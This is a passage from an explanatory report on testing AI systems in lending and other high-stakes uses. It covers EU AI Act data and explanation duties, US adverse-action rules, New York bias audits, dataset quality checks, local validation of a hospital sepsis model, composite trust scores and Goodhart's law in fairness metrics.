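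Averaging also lets a method make up for false explanations by being brief and stable. The earlier blanket explanation, "your income was too low", could get the top rating for both robustness and brevity. Even with the lowest possible rating for faithfulness, it would then score $(0.2+1+1)/3=0.73$ and rank second only to SHAP. Requiring a minimum score in each category would prevent this, but the Act gives no basis for choosing that minimum.

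Sovrano and colleagues state that their scores do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the methods in their set. They recommend using the scores to choose promising methods. Because a high score describes a method in general and Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of a specific decision, the lender would still have to check that the explanation is accurate for that applicant, express it in plain words and describe the part its staff played in the decision.

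### What regulators can inspect

Regulators will have more than black-box access. Under Article 74 of the Act, market surveillance authorities can get a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives the Commission's AI Office similar powers and some others. The Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it, require the company to keep relevant data, inspect its premises and appoint independent experts. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. They exclude systems that financial institutions provide under financial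 supervision, so the national supervisor would normally still oversee a bank's own loan model.

National bodies that enforce equality law can request documents through the market authority. If the documents do not establish whether discrimination has occurred, they can ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system. A paired test or a comparison of approval rates would suit this purpose.

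The amended Act also helps some companies test the AI systems they buy. If the lender uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess credit applications, it gives the system a high-risk purpose, and so becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. From December 2027, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes to the lender and give it targeted technical access for testing and validation. The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a lender should read the original provider's terms before relying on that access.

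### Adverse-action notices in the United States

US lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning became common. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or to tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

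The commentary accepts several ways of finding the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another compares them with the average among all applicants. The two can produce different reasons for the same refusal, as in this invented example:

| | Points for income | Points for debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
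| Refused applicant | 10 | 12 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 15 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 21 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, this applicant is 5 points short on income and 8 on debt ratio, so debt ratio is the main reason for the denial. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 12 and 9, so the main reason is income. Regulation B lets the lender choose which comparison to use. A tester using SHAP has to make the same choice of reference. Like Article 86, Regulation B does not require advice on how to get approved next time.

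The scoring system in this example adds up separate points for each factor. A model that combines inputs in more complicated ways has no such points, so a lender using it needs another way to find the principal reasons. Feature attribution is one option, but the notice has to state factors that the lender actually used, so the lender should test the reasons with further queries before sending the notice.

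The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk addresses whether a bank's models are sound enough to rely on. It would cover the loan model but not the lender's language model, because the guidance excludes generative AI.

### Bias audits in New York City

The best-known law that requires a fairness calculation is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

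The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that returns scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. These calculations require only outputs and group labels, so an auditor with only black-box access can do them.

The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has met the audit requirement, although a rejected candidate might use that figure in a discrimination claim. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from separate federal guidelines of 1978. Under those guidelines, smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give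 low priority to enforcing rules against unintended disparities of this kind, but it did not repeal the employment statute under which candidates can sue.

Evidence on compliance with the city's law is discouraging. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and the law lets employers decide whether theirs are covered. Employers also have a reason not to publish poor results, so the published audits may be more favorable than audits overall.

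Enforcement has not resolved this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the loan model, mapping would include identifying who could be harmed by a wrong refusal, and measuring would include the tests of flips and approval rates. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

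Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, is closer to a testing kit. It combines software tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with a checklist of the company's procedures, organised around 11 principles. The software tests were built for models that classify cases or predict numbers, so they would suit the loan model better than the language model. For language models, Singapore has released a separate toolkit called Project Moonshot.

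A company can run AI Verify on its own premises, without giving its model or data to the government, and show the resulting report to customers. AI Verify sets no ethical standard that a model must meet, and its developers warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. A lender that wants to use the report as evidence must therefore state its own limits and explain why they suit its applicants.

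## How are datasets checked against legal requirements?

A test score does not reveal flaws that the training data and test data share. Suppose the lender's software has wrongly recorded 100 of the 2,000 applicants as defaulters because their last payments arrived late. If the training data contain the same mistake, the model learns to refuse such people, and the test counts each refusal as correct. The measured error rate is then 24% when the real rate is 29%. More test records from the same software would not reveal the problem. Finding it requires comparing the records with the actual payments, which takes outside-the-box access.

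Article 10 of the AI Act regulates the data for high-risk systems separately from the model. It covers the training data the model learns from, the validation data developers use to tune it, and the testing data they keep for the final check. If a system does not learn from data, the requirements apply only to its testing data. For credit scoring, Article 10 applies from December 2027, as do the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

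### Article 10, phrase by phrase

The table takes phrases from the current text, the European Commission's *Article 10*, and turns each into a check on the loan data.

| Phrase | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "relevant" | Do the records concern the decision the model will make? | Compare the types of loan, the dates and the definition of default with current business |
| "sufficiently representative" | Do the records resemble future applicants? | Compare the shares of groups, regions and income bands, singly and combined |
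| "free of errors" | Are the values and outcomes correct? | Look for impossible values and duplicates, and compare a sample with payment records |
| "complete" | What is missing? | Count blanks by field and by group, and count applicants with no known outcome |
| "the origin of data" | Where did the records come from, and why did someone collect them? | Trace each field to its source |
| "in view of the intended purpose" | How good is good enough for this use? | Estimate how much each flaw could change the result |

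The words "to the best extent possible" qualify both "free of errors" and "complete". The Commission's non-binding summary above the article omits them, so there the requirement reads as datasets that must be free of errors. The article also allows a provider to meet the criteria with a combination of datasets, so the lender could add records from another source if its own file has too few people from one group. The article sets no numerical limit for any of these criteria.

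### Is group B large enough?

Group B makes up 20% of the loan test set. Suppose it makes up 30% of the people who actually apply. A representative file of 2,000 would then contain about 1,400 people from group A and 600 from group B, instead of 1,600 and 400. A chi-squared test compares these observed counts $O$ with the expected counts $E$:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=\frac{(1{,}600-1{,}400)^2}{1{,}400}+\frac{(400-600)^2}{600}\approx 95$$

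Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the test decisively rejects a match. Banks often use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether their applicants have changed. With $q$ for a group's share of the test set and $p$ for its share of real applicants,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum(q-p)\ln\frac{q}{p}=0.1\ln\frac{0.8}{0.7}-0.1\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}\approx 0.054$$

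By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no important difference, so the same file passes.

The chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain the difference, while the PSI measures only its size. With 50 applications and the same shares, chi-squared would be 2.4 and the file would pass, but the PSI would still be 0.054. With 2,000 applications, the chi-squared test rejects any share for group B outside roughly 28% to 32%, while the PSI stays below its warning threshold until the share falls to about 17%. A provider could therefore get either result by choosing its measure after seeing the data.

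Neither measure shows whether the mismatch matters for the purpose of the test. The model is wrong about 25% of group A and 20% of group B, so reweighting the results to the real shares changes the overall error rate only from 24% to 23.5%. The 12.5-point approval gap does not change, because the tester calculates each group's approval rate separately. The mismatch mainly makes the estimate of the gap less precise. Its margin of error is 5.4 points with the current file and would be 4.7 with 600 people from group B. The file is arguably representative enough for measuring this gap.

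That conclusion holds only if the 400 people resemble the rest of group B. If they include too many high earners, reweighting the whole group will not correct its approval rate. The tester should therefore compare incomes, regions and types of job within each group.

Article 10 also requires datasets to reflect the setting where people will use the system, including its geography. If the lender plans to open in a rural region, the tester needs enough rural applicants to measure the model's errors there. Estimating an error rate near 20% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 people, or 3% of the file. A smaller subgroup may make up the correct share of the file and still have too few people to test.

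### Missing values, age and origin

Testers often drop incomplete records, which can hide a gap between groups. Suppose the number of years employed is blank for 60 applicants from group B and for almost nobody in group A, because more people in group B are self-employed. In daily use, the lender's software fills each blank with a typical value, and the model approves 12 of the 60. A tester who drops those 60 applicants finds 188 approvals among the other 340 people in group B, an approval rate of 55% instead of 50%, so the gap between the groups appears to be about 7 percentage points instead of 12.5.

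The lender's file also lacks outcomes for refused applicants. Article 10 requires the provider to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and consider how to address them. It also highlights systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. The loan model is one such system, because its refusals affect the data it later receives.

The tester can check the age of the data by sorting the applications by date. If the error rate is 20% in the older half and 28% in the newer half, the average of 24% understates the errors that new applicants are likely to face. Deleting old records would make the data more current but might leave too few people in group B.

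Checking the origin of data requires documents, because no statistic shows why someone collected a record. The provider's practices must cover the original purpose of collection for personal data, as well as assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For example, one bank branch might record a default after 30 days without payment and another after 90. Even if both branches followed their own rule perfectly, identical borrowers would be labelled differently in the combined file.

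### Label errors

A label is the recorded correct answer for a case, here whether the person repaid. *Recital 67*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explicitly applies the quality criteria to labels.

Random label errors usually make a model look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

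$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If a model's true accuracy is 76% and 5% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 73.4%. Errors that also affect the training data can instead raise measured accuracy above true accuracy, as in the late payments example.

To estimate the error rate, the tester can compare the labels of 200 randomly chosen records with the payment histories. If 10 labels are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. The tester should also compare error rates between groups, because an overall rate of 5% could mean 2.5% in group A and 15% in group B.

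In their 2021 paper *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller measured label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and human reviewers confirmed that about half of them were wrong. The three researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set.

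Label errors can affect the choice between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models tended to reproduce the mistaken labels more often than smaller ones. They estimated that a 6% increase in the prevalence of mislabelled images would be enough for the small ResNet-18 to outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A lender choosing between two credit models with similar scores should check the labels on the cases where the models disagree, since those cases determine which model scores higher.

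### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when a model is tested using information that it would not have about new cases. The simplest cause is a record that appears in both the training and test data. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test applications are also in the training data, and the model gets 94% of these right and 74% of the others. Its overall accuracy on the test is 76%, but its accuracy for new applicants is 74%.

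Software can easily find exact copies if the tester has both files. Near-copies are harder to find, such as a second application from the same person a month later with a slightly higher income. Putting all of a person's applications in the same file keeps these near-copies from being split between the two. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) gives the outline of a draft European data standard. The outline includes a section on the "semantic independence of testing data", which suggests a stricter requirement than deleting identical rows.

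A field can also leak the answer if its value only becomes known after the lender's decision. For example, a model can predict defaults very well in a test if the file includes the number of payment reminders the lender sent, but nobody has received a reminder when they apply. The tester should check when each value became available and remove any that the lender would not know when making the decision.

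In their 2023 paper *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies on predicting civil wars. Some of these studies had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but the complex models had no substantial advantage after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Even a routine repair to the data can cause leakage, as when one research team filled in missing values using the training and test data together.

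A tester with only black-box access cannot compare the training and test data, but can collect new applications after the provider has finished training. If the model does much worse on these than on the provider's test set, possible reasons include leakage and a change in the applicants. The gap therefore justifies a request for the training data, but does not prove that the provider made a mistake.

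### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare approval rates between ethnic groups, a lender needs data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law generally prohibits using unless an exception applies. The same restriction covers other "special categories" of data, including religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

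Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but this exception covered no one else. The July 2026 amendments replaced it with a broader one in Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, states that deployers' actions and other kinds of system can also cause harmful bias. A lender that buys its loan model from a vendor can therefore use the exception to test for ethnic bias itself.

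The permission comes with six conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out in full. For the lender they mean:

1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the lender documents that access.
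4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The lender's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Read literally, the fourth condition stops an outside auditor from seeing each applicant's ethnicity. The lender could instead give the auditor the number of applicants and approvals in each group. The auditor could calculate the approval gap from those counts, but would have to trust them. The fifth condition complicates repeated audits, because the lender may have deleted the group labels by the time it wants to test the next version of the model.

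All such use must also be "strictly necessary". According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies called in January 2026 for that limit to remain, along with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, and the final text keeps the phrase. Meeting the limit depends partly on sample size. With ethnicity data for a random 600 of the 2,000 applicants, the lender could measure the 12.5-point gap to within about 10 points either way, enough to show that a gap exists. With data for all 2,000, the margin is 5.4 points. To justify using everyone's data, the lender would have to explain why it needs the extra precision.

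Article 4a resolves the conflict by allowing a narrow kind of use. Its second paragraph, which covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk, states that it creates no obligation to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias once Article 10 applies. They can prepare now, because the chapter of the Act containing Article 4a already applies.

No standard yet defines "strictly necessary". In June 2025 Davenport, who leads the European working group on data and bias standards, said the group was not standardising the exception in Article 10(5) because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement. Davenport added that the committee lacked specific expertise and had no earlier work to draw on.

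### Standards for data quality

The most detailed published standard is ISO/IEC 5259-2, from November 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition, adopts it without changes. The standard provides measures, and guidance on reporting the results, for 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, currentness, balance, relevance, representativeness and similarity. A lender could use it to organise the checks above, but would still have to decide how many missing values or label errors are acceptable for its loans.

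Estonia's catalogue of standards lists no directive or regulation for ISO/IEC 5259-2, so following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

CEN-CENELEC's technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18115, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (November 2024), explains how the AI Act, other EU laws and international standards on data relate to each other. It can help a lender find the right standard, but it is an overview, so a vendor's statement that its data "comply with TR 18115" would mean little.

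CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18284, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, corresponds most closely to Article 10 of the EU AI Act. It is meant to define metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gave 15 June as the target for sending the draft to the Commission. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July.

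Its companion, prEN 18283, will help determine how providers test for bias. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the draft opened for public comment in October and argues that the adopted standards' interpretation of fairness will in effect define compliance. According to ETUC, the draft covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. If a lender deliberately scored one ethnic group lower, discrimination law would apply instead.

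Public comment can change a draft considerably. The quality management standard EN 18286 received 1,288 comments and did not get enough votes when its enquiry closed in January 2026. It took almost nine more months to gain legal effect. If the data and bias standards meet similar resistance, providers may have little time to apply them before December 2027.

Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that ETSI, another European standards body, has already published 18 metrics for data quality. Tests of the metrics on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

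## What do the scores not tell an organisation that deploys AI?

Suppose the lender bought its loan model from a vendor, and the vendor's test report lists an error rate of 24%, a flip rate of 3% and a 12.5-point gap in approval rates. Even if these figures are correct, they apply to the vendor's test applicants and the version of the model the vendor tested, while the lender needs to know what will happen to its own applicants.

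### From the vendor's test to the deployer's cases

Hospitals have the same problem with a widely used model from Epic, a US maker of medical-records software. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

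| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that led to sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The vendor's AUC held up well, but a hospital also has to choose a cut-off. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. All four hospital systems had already adjusted the model to their own past patients, which may explain part of the spread in cut-offs, but they still needed to test it locally.

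Wong and colleagues' 60% figure excludes the roughly 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour, before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs. With them included, the cut-off caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases. The share might be higher at a hospital with a faster laboratory.

A different base rate could cause the same problem for the loan model. In the vendor's file, 60% of applicants would repay, and the model approves 80% of those people and 30% of the others, so 20% of approved applicants default. If only 40% of the lender's applicants would repay and the two approval rates stay the same, 36% of approved applicants will default.

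### The model and the system around it

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the same sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston, without adjusting it locally. Taking one score per hospital stay, they found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to each alert. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

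Many hospitals let staff mute the alerts temporarily. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the same model's AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute this to early false alerts silencing later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. However, the size of the drop depends on the method. Wong and colleagues also analysed individual scores, with a four-hour window and locally adjusted models, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86.

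Staff who override a model can also change the fairness of the final decisions. Suppose loan officers review the loan model's refusals and approve another 100 people from group A and 10 from group B. The approval rates rise to 68.8% and 52.5%, but their ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The lender's decisions would then fail the four-fifths rule, even though the vendor's report would still show that the model complies with it.

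The lender's language model might also depend on search software that retrieves the relevant part of the lending policy for each application. If the search returns last year's policy, the model can follow it correctly and still refuse people who qualify under the current one. A tester who supplies the right policy by hand will not see this failure. Testers can catch it by treating the whole process as the black box, submitting applications through the same channel as customers and recording the decisions customers would receive.

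### When the report goes out of date

A test report applies to one version of a model. Version 2 of the sepsis model outperformed version 1 at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, where version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Yet in August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, so good results for version 2 did not apply to the model they had.

The lender can detect a model update by resubmitting old applications. With 300 of them, it has about a 95% chance of noticing an update that alters 1% of decisions at random. Drift, a change in the applicants or in how their data relate to repayment, needs a different check, because an unchanged model gives the same answers to old applications even if it has become much worse at judging new ones.

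Drift shows up only in new cases, and repayment records take months or years to arrive. Meanwhile, the lender can monitor its approval rate. With 500 applications a month and a usual rate of 60%, the monthly rate would stay within about 4 percentage points of 60% in 95% of months if only chance affected it. An alarm set at that limit would give at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. Setting it at 6.6 points (three standard errors) makes false alarms rare but misses smaller changes. A real change in the approval rate is a reason to investigate, but it may be harmless.

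The model can also affect the records that people later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced version 2, which is some reassurance.

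### How much failure is acceptable?

No test result can tell an organisation whether a model's error rate is acceptable, because that depends on what each error costs and who bears the cost. The loan model's 480 errors consist of 240 loans to people who default and 240 refusals of people who would repay. Suppose each default costs the lender 5,000 and each mistaken refusal costs it 500 in lost profit, for a total of 1.32 million. A stricter cut-off might produce 140 defaults and 440 mistaken refusals, which would raise the error rate from 24% to 29% but reduce the lender's cost to 0.92 million.

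The stricter cut-off lowers the vendor's accuracy score but leaves the lender better off financially, and it denies loans to another 200 people who would have repaid. Someone at the lender has to decide, within legal limits, whether that is acceptable.

### Composite trust scores

Some evaluators combine robustness, fairness and explainability into one number. The result depends on weights that someone has to choose. Take two invented models:

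| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Explainability | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Half the weight on fairness, a quarter on each of the others | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Model 1 wins when robustness, fairness and explainability have equal weights, but loses when fairness counts for half. A much smaller change in the weights would also reverse the result. If explainability keeps its third of the weight, the models tie when fairness has 36.7% and robustness 30%. Few organisations could justify choosing between 33% and 37% as the weight for fairness.

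Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, built a composite from 21 metrics: eight for explainability, six for fairness, three for robustness and four for sustainability, which covers computation and carbon emissions. They compared three kinds of neural network on data about credit, income and diabetes, training them to similar accuracy and repeating each experiment five times. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. They averaged the metrics within each dimension, then averaged the four dimensions. These are the results on the German Credit dataset, with one row added to show the effect of leaving out sustainability:

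| | Multilayer perceptron | Tabular ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Explainability | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Sustainability | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Average of all four | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average without sustainability | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The perceptron, the simplest of the three models, ranks first whether or not computing costs count as part of trustworthiness. A lender that leaves those costs out would reverse the order of the other two.

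No model was best at everything. Nguyen and Do describe the transformer as strong on explainability and fairness at a high environmental cost, the perceptron as robust and efficient, and the ResNet as balanced. Their results only partly support this description. The transformer was the fairest model on the credit data but the least fair on the diabetes data, and the ResNet was the fairest on the income data.

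The averages also hide results that a lender would want to see. The perceptron scored 0.90 for fairness on the credit data even though its false-positive rates for men and women differed by 33 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise because only a fifth of the dataset's 1,000 records were used for testing. The ResNet's low robustness score comes almost entirely from one metric, the sensitivity of its training loss to small input changes, on which it scored zero. Under attack, it lost 4 percentage points of accuracy, slightly less than the perceptron's 5. The attack uses gradients, so a lender with only black-box access could not repeat it.

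Nguyen and Do consider the four separate scores more useful than the total. A deployer could also set a minimum score for each property, as with the explanation scores for the AI Act.

The three properties can also conflict within a single model. Suppose the vendor lowers the loan model's 3% flip rate by making it rely less on income and more on postcode, which stays the same when an applicant misstates their income. Postcode partly stands in for group membership, so the approval gap may widen, and an applicant who is told they were refused because of their postcode can do little about it. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend measuring the other properties before and after any change meant to improve robustness.

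### When a metric becomes a target

The postcode example is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law this familiar form. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control.

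A model's score can be treated as its true quality plus an error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of optimising the score depends on which of the two has more extreme values. Choosing the top scorers still finds good models if very high quality is more common than very large errors. If large errors are more common, the top scorers are mostly models with large errors, and pushing the score higher can become useless or even lower the true quality.

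A vendor that reports only overall fairness scores can show an improvement even when a model has become worse on some types of question. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, 2026) trained three small language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them on nine attributes. Some test questions gave too little information for an answer. For example, a text mentions a male and a female preschool teacher, the question is which of them is good at the job, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Over all questions, accuracy improved for most attributes. On the questions without enough information, however, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance, and accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

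Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found similar side effects with four other techniques on ten models. Reducing one bias often increased another or made the model worse at telling sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. Testing this ability matters because a model that picks sentences at random gets a perfect score for lack of bias on their measure. The problem also occurs outside language models. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), methods aimed at one protected attribute reduced fairness for others in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% of cases for the worst method.

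Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that the city built to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city chose one fairness measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags. In a first test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data, that gap nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

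In the Dutch register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam listed its bias analysis as one of the pilot's advantages. The bias reversed during the pilot, which ran from June to August 2023. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it in November 2023.

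Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The cut-off was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. That would explain the extra investigations but not the new bias. The model had passed the chosen measure on one set of applicants but was still biased on the next.

### What practitioners think an audit should cover

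Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what a robustness audit needs. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and drew 43 requirements from them, such as stating what the audit excludes and retesting after important changes. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the ratings, 81% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and every requirement reached at least 72%.

The survey measured opinion, and the researchers state that it does not show that following the requirements improves audits. Few people would disagree that an auditor should check data quality, so high agreement was likely. Only 8% of the people invited replied, and many of them were inexperienced, with 57% aged 18 to 24 and 40% having less than a year's experience of assessing robustness.

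The comments may be more useful to a deployer than the ratings. Two respondents pointed out that the list ignored outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. An audit should identify the external models, data and services that a system depends on, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. The lender, for example, may get data on its applicants' debts from a credit bureau. If the bureau starts to include instalment purchases, debt ratios will rise immediately and the model will refuse more people, even though neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

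### What a deployer can do, and what it costs

The lender can fill many of these gaps with black-box tests of its own:

1. **Set the criteria first.** Before seeing any results, write down the largest acceptable flip rate, approval gap and cost of errors, and who can approve an exception.
2. **Test on past loans.** Run the model on loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. With 400 of them, an error rate near 24% has a margin of about 4 percentage points, though the result covers only people whom the lender approved.
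3. **Run the model silently.** Let it score new applications while the existing process makes the decisions, as Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals did. Then choose the cut-off.
4. **Test the whole process.** Include the software, the data suppliers and the officers' overrides.
5. **Monitor and retest.** Resubmit 300 old applications after each update. Repeat the full test if many decisions change, or when the lender enters a new region or changes a data supplier.

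Testing can be expensive, especially for a small lender. One respondent in Owotogbe and colleagues' study warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another against retesting after every minor change. The researchers accept that a limited budget may mean fewer tests, as long as the auditor then claims less.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam spent hundreds of thousands of euros over several years, hired consultants, audited its model extensively for bias and consulted welfare recipients. The system still failed, so spending on responsible development didn't guarantee a fair model. But a pilot revealed the failure within months, before the city had adopted the model permanently.

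Neither Lighthouse Reports nor Owotogbe and colleagues compare the cost of testing with the losses it prevents, so a deployer has to estimate both. If a full retest costs the lender 20,000 and a default costs 5,000, the retest pays for itself if it prevents four defaults, not counting any benefit to applicants. For a model that only decides which customers receive a newsletter, the same retest would probably be a waste of money.
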